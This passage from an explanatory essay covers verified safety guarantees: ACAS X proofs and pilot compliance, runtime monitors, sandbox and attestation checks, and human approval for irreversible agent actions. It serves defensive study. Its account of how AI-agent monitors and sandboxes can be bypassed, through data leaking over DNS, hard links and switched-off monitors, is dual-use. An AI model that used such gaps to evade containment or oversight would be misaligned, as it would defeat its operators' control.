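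ARIA has since changed that plan. In November 2025, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the program would stop investing in specialized AI systems and expand its mathematical tools instead, because general AI models had improved faster than expected. Dalrymple later became a technical advisor, and the new director, Ammann, published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She writes that £18 million moved from training AI models to building tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027.

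Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because people can describe software far more exactly than customers or viruses. In an earlier US military research program, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. In the past, proofs took too much work as systems grew, and this is the obstacle AI is most likely to change.

The original ambition is still reflected in the list of later applications, which includes power grids, medical devices and epidemics. For some scientific models, Ammann suggests the more modest goal of checking consistency instead of correctness. She expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so the program also funds tools to help people audit those. Someone who receives a proof also needs a reason to believe that it describes the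 system in front of them, a problem that is on her list and that critics had raised too.

### Two aircraft and a table of advice

Aircraft collision avoidance is a favorable case for a world model because the harm is easy to define and aircraft obey well-known equations. Large passenger aircraft carry TCAS, a system that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration designed ACAS X to succeed it. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the development team to find out when ACAS X's advice is safe, and described the work in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015).

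ACAS X gets its advice from an enormous table of scores, which a computer optimized in advance. The table was too big to verify directly, so the researchers proceeded in three steps:

1. For each piece of advice, they worked out a *safe region*, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advice keeps the aircraft apart. "Apart" means never within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.
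2. They proved, with a theorem prover for continuous motion, that every flight path that starts in the region and follows the advice is safe.
3. They compared the table's advice with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points.

The proof relied on these assumptions:

- Neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, and the other aircraft also keeps a constant vertical speed.
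- The system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly.
- There is only one other aircraft, and it has no collision avoidance system of its own.
- The pilot starts to comply within a set delay, normally at most five seconds, and changes the vertical speed with at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared.

A simple case shows how much depends on the pilot. Two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same height, and ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. The aircraft reaches that speed after about three seconds. From then on, the height gained after t seconds of climbing is

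25t − 25²/(2 × 8) ≈ 25t − 39 feet.

This passes 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. With a five-second delay, the pilot needs 10.6 seconds of warning before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. A pilot who waits ten seconds has gained about one foot by then. (The actual safe region is stricter, because the model also lets the pilot dive during the delay.)

With a three-second delay, the table's advice failed the test at 15.2 billion grid points (2.3%) where some other advice would have passed. The other 97.7% includes points where no advice was provably safe, so it is not a safety rate.

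In one of the failures, a pilot was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another aircraft, 1,200 feet higher, was descending at the same rate. Without any advisory, the two would have crossed altitudes well before they came close horizontally. ACAS X advised the pilot not to climb, so the aircraft leveled off where the other was about to arrive. An inaccurate timing estimate in the table caused the error, and the developers began improving it.

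Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) add in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* that the developers had independently found a similar failure by simulation. The developers also considered many of the billions of failures false alarms, because ACAS X can change its advice as the aircraft get closer. When the researchers allowed for later corrections, which their more conservative model had ignored, the count fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The check ran for about eight days on a cluster of ten machines and did not cover the values that ACAS X computes between grid points.

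Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) later relaxed some of the assumptions in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, where the other aircraft may maneuver independently, even in the worst possible way. They still have to limit its vertical acceleration, because nobody can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. They prove that a safe maneuver always exists under their conditions, but not that the pilot will fly it.

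The work is also becoming less laborious. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the earlier ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, and describes a method that derives the formula for a safe region automatically.

### What pilots did

People can check the assumption about pilots against records. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) did this for TCAS at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization. Their paper, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, covers a year of flights in core European airspace and 1,176 pieces of advice that lasted long enough for a pilot to respond. International rules call for a response within five seconds, the same as the normal delay in the ACAS X model.

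Pilots followed only 38% of the advice. Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's Going On Up There?* that in 58% of cases pilots did not follow it or flew the opposite way. Responses improved markedly when the advice lasted at least 12 seconds, though almost a third were still wrong. FlightGlobal reports that the share of correct responses to instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, however long the instruction lasted.

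These figures are about TCAS, and the study's criteria for compliance differ from the model's. If pilots treated ACAS X the same way, though, the assumption about them would fail in roughly 58% of encounters, and the formula for conservative models would give

P(H) ≤ 0.58.

The true risk is far lower, because most aircraft miss each other even when a pilot ignores the advice. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that its study cannot directly determine how much safety is reduced. The proof cannot provide the lower figure either, because it covers only pilots who follow the advice.

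ACAS X supports the proponents' view that a model can usefully cover physics, but also the critics' doubts about modelling people. Its world model of two aircraft was good enough to expose dangerous advice in a real system. However, its assumption about how trained pilots follow a short instruction in an emergency would have been wrong more often than right. Ana's customers are not trained and have no instruction to follow, and nothing like an aircraft's maximum acceleration limits how many of them may act on a message from her agent. For anything that depends on how people respond, a wider model gives her more assumptions to check.

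## Can the assumptions be checked while the system runs?

The ACAS X proof assumes that a pilot starts to comply within a set delay, and the aircraft's instruments can show within seconds whether the pilot has done so. Many other assumptions concern things that a sensor or program can measure during operation. An operator who learns in time that one of them is false may still be able to prevent harm.

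### Comparing each step with the model

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that renaming a file with a proved model of a bouncing ball to "car" and proving it again makes no actual car safer. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a way to connect a proved model with a real machine by deriving a *monitor* from the model. The monitor is a small program that compares sensor readings with what the model allows and starts a safe fallback action when the readings don't match.

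Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose the tank holds m = 10 liters and now contains x = 8, and a controller adjusts the flow at least every ε = 4 seconds. The model allows an inflow f of at most (m − x)/ε = 0.5 liters per second, so that the tank is no more than full when the controller next runs. When the sensor gives a new level x′ after t seconds, the main conditions to check are

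f ≤ (m − x)/ε, t ≤ ε and x′ = x + ft.

At 0.5 liters per second, the level should be 9 liters after two seconds. If the sensor reads 9.4, water is coming from a source the model leaves out. The tank isn't full yet, so the fallback can still drain it before it overflows. A monitor that checked only whether the level was above 10 would raise the alarm too late.

To derive these conditions, a theorem prover tries to prove that the model can get from any reading to any later one. This isn't true in general, so the prover leaves some statements unproved, which become the conditions to check at runtime. If every pair of consecutive readings passes, the readings form a possible run of the model. The original proof covers all such runs, so the system is safe at every reading.

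Mitsch and Platzer use three kinds of monitor:

- A *controller monitor* checks each command before it takes effect.
- A *model monitor* checks whether the latest readings fit the model.
- A *prediction monitor* checks whether a deviation of limited size could make the system unsafe before the next check.

In a simulation with checks every two seconds, the controller monitor blocked an excessive inflow at four seconds. An unexpected extra inflow began at twelve seconds, and the model monitor detected it at fourteen. The fallback still kept the tank safe because the extra inflow was small.

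### A car on ice

A vehicle that brakes steadily at b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop from a speed of v, a formula that Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use for trains in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*. Suppose a proof shows that a car at 20 meters per second stops within

20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 meters,

on the assumption that its brakes slow it by 6 meters per second every second. On ice they manage only 3, and the car needs 66.7 meters.

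A monitor would notice almost at once. After a tenth of a second of braking, the model predicts a speed of 19.4 meters per second, but the car is still doing 19.7. If the obstacle was 40 meters away when braking began, though, the car hits it at

√(20² − 2 × 3 × 40) = 12.6 meters per second,

or about 45 kilometers per hour. The monitor worked perfectly, but the best fallback is to brake as hard as possible, and the car was already doing that.

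A prediction monitor could have prevented the crash by acting earlier. To allow for an icy road, where the brakes slow the car by only 3 meters per second squared, it must limit the car to √(2 × 3 × 40) = 15.5 meters per second when the obstacle is 40 meters away. The same limit applies on dry roads, where 21.9 meters per second would be safe. The monitor also needs some limit on how bad the brakes can be, because no speed is safe if they might not work at all. Mitsch and Platzer's guarantee that the fallback works therefore holds only if the real system's deviation from the model stays within a known bound.

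Feng and colleagues make this caution less restrictive by starting with a pessimistic limit and relaxing it as measurements come in. Once the car has good evidence that its brakes can slow it by at least 5 meters per second squared, it is allowed to travel at 20 meters per second at a distance of 40 meters. But braking on a dry stretch doesn't reveal ice around the corner. In one of their examples, a train runs on track of unknown slope, and they assume that the slope's effect changes by at most a fixed amount per meter, so a measurement provides less information about track further away. A patch of ice can begin abruptly, so a similar assumption about grip might fail.

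### Learning which model is right

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) deals with learning agents whose designers do not know which model is correct. The agent starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof, and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. It discards any model that an observation contradicts. With candidates for dry road and ice, the car would approach the obstacle at no more than 15.5 meters per second until a brake test ruled out ice. The agent can also choose a safe action in order to rule out a candidate.

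Fulton and Platzer prove that such an agent never reaches an unsafe state if one of the starting models is accurate. In a simulation of one car following another, their method avoided every safety violation and had 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method over 1,000 training episodes. They assumed that the starting models included the true one, so the simulation didn't test whether designers can list the right models for a real road.

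Suppose the road is covered in oil and the brakes give only 1. The observations then contradict both candidate models, so none remain. In the published pseudocode of the basic algorithm, the agent may then take any action, because every action counts as safe under all the models in an empty set. The PocketFlow proof has the same problem with an empty list of documents. A real system should treat an empty set of models as an alarm and stop.

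A single observation can refute a model that makes exact predictions, but refuting a model that gives only probabilities takes more observations. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) describes monitors that score a model's predictions over time, and *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) treats the model as a hypothesis that each new observation may count against.

Ana could test her assumption that at most 20% of refund claims are false. She asks customers to return their broken lamps and keeps a score that starts at 1. She doubles it for every false claim and multiplies it by 0.75 for every honest one. If each claim has at most a 20% chance of being false, regardless of the claims before it, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A score of 20 is therefore good evidence that the assumption is wrong. If 40% of claims are false, the score takes about 30 claims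 on average to reach 20. At ten claims a day, that is three days and about twelve false refunds, which could cost her nearly $6,000.

### Checks around a software perimeter

Software can sometimes detect a false assumption before it causes harm. Ana's file gate could catch the symbolic link that defeated it by getting the opened file's real path from the operating system and returning the contents only if that path is in the public folder. The link to her tax file would resolve to `/work/private/tax.txt`, so the gate would refuse the request.

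The new check can also miss a forbidden file, because it relies on the name the operating system reports. A *hard link* gives a file a second name. If someone had created one for the tax file in the public folder, the operating system would report the public name and the gate would return the tax file's contents.

AWS checks some of its distributed systems against their models after the fact. According to an article in ACM Queue, an AWS team built a tool called PObserve in 2023 that compares a service's logs with a formal specification of its design. It can show that the running program departs from the design, but it would miss any effect the logs don't record.

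Other checks concern the machine and network around the perimeter. Someone can test whether a network is closed by running a program inside the sandbox that tries to contact an outside server. This would have helped before the misconfigured hacking tests. The program should try web connections, direct connections to IP addresses, and DNS lookups, which can carry data out even where a firewall blocks web traffic. The tester should also run it on an ordinary connected machine to confirm that the server registers successful attempts. Someone other than the network's builder should do this, because a builder is likely to test only the routes they remembered to close.

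One successful connection proves that the network is open, but failed attempts show only that the routes tried were closed at that moment. The tester therefore has to repeat the test before each run and after each change.

*Attestation* checks that a machine has loaded the verified code. As the machine starts, it computes a *hash* of each piece of software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does, and a security chip records the hashes. The person checking the machine sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the record, using a secret key. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old answer as new. The person then compares the hashes with those of the verified version.

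Attestation gives Ana a reason to believe that her machine is running the program the proof covers, provided she trusts the chip's maker. It doesn't show that the program is right for her purpose. If she approved a configuration that guards `/work` instead of `/work/public`, attestation would confirm that the gate is using that configuration. It may also miss a change that an attacker makes in memory after the machine starts.

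### A list with owners and tests

Suppliers often design car components without knowing which car they will go into. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a component a *safety element out of context*. The supplier writes down the assumptions under which the component is safe, and the carmaker has to confirm that they hold in its car. The supplier of a brake controller might assume, for example, that the controller's power supply never fails for more than a few milliseconds. If the car can't ensure this, someone has to change the car or the component.

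The maker of a verified sandbox, as the supplier, has to state the assumptions its proof depends on. The seL4 project does this well in its published list, but whoever builds a product on seL4 still has to confirm that each assumption holds for that product.

Assumptions can be checked while the system runs only if they are precise enough to test. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers about computer-controlled physical systems and found that researchers rarely state them in a precise, testable form. Only 8.5% of the subject labels they assigned to the assumptions concerned sensors and perception, compared with 53.8% for modeling. Assumptions about human behavior were also rare, but the survey left out research on how people interact with such systems.

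Li and colleagues excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", because no observation could show them to be false. Ana can apply the same rule to her own list. One paper in the survey gives a good example to follow. It assumes that at most k of any m consecutive sensor measurements are missing, which anyone with the sensor's records can check.

A test is of little use if nobody acts on the result. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying a signal, a threshold, a response with a deadline and a responsible authority for every monitored assumption. Part of Ana's list might look like this, if Ben looks after her computers:

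| Assumption | Test | If it fails | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach the payment service only through the gateway | Try to connect directly before each run | Do not start the agent | Ben |
| The gateway runs the verified code and the approved policy | Attestation at every start | Withhold the payment password | Ben |
| At most 20% of claims are false | Inspect returned lamps and update the score | Stop payments the same day | Ana |
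| Ana notices false claims before she approves them | Mix known false claims in with the real ones | Give her fewer claims to review | Ben |
| Customers check the agent's safety advice before they follow it | None | Unknown | Ana |

The monitors add assumptions too. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves limits on the risk from an untrusted planner, but only if no action bypasses the monitor (effect exclusivity again) and the designers have already shown that the fallback is safe. In practice, a monitor can also use outdated readings or the wrong threshold, or raise so many false alarms that Ben switches it off.

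### Assumptions without a sensor

The last row of the table has no test. Suppose a customer asks whether a lamp with a cracked cable is safe to use, and the agent wrongly answers yes. The gateway can record the answer, but it can't observe whether the customer plugs in the lamp. Ana might learn how often people follow bad advice by surveying some customers afterwards, but that would be too late for those who had already followed it. If she can't accept that risk, she has to stop the agent from answering such questions, which requires a way to recognize them.

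*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a monitor also cannot directly check some technical properties that people can verify in advance. For example, noninterference compares two states, and a monitor can observe only one of them.

### Actions that leave time for a correction

For the car on ice, detection came too late because the obstacle was too close. Software designers can often choose the equivalent of that distance by delaying an action's effect or making the action reversible. A delay of length h helps if

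time to detect + time to respond < h.

Suppose a returned lamp takes five days to reach Ana and she needs another day to inspect it. A two-day hold on refunds would end before she finished. A seven-day hold would be long enough, but every honest customer would have to wait a week.

She could also pay $50 at once and the rest when the lamp arrives, so a false claim would usually cost her $50 instead of up to $499. When she changes the agent's software, she could let the new version handle ten claims and inspect the results before giving it more. A mistake would then affect ten customers instead of hundreds.

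The gateway can enforce such rules as boundary properties, but it still relies on Ana to inspect the lamp properly.

The usual way to handle deletions is to move the data to a holding area and erase it only after some weeks. This works if the agent has no permission to empty the holding area and someone has tested that the data can be restored. Stopping the agent is not always a safe fallback. If it stops halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, some records may be in both and others in neither, unless the software can undo the whole move.

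Even a successful reversal doesn't undo everything that happened in the meantime, as PocketOS's customers found. A delay protects a secret only if the delay comes before the message is sent.

This suggests letting the agent take reversible actions freely and requiring human approval only for irreversible ones. If Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible is roughly right, people would see far fewer prompts and might read them more carefully. However, someone has to classify the actions, and the correct classification can change. Deleting a file is reversible only while a copy exists, and the agent may have already deleted the copy.
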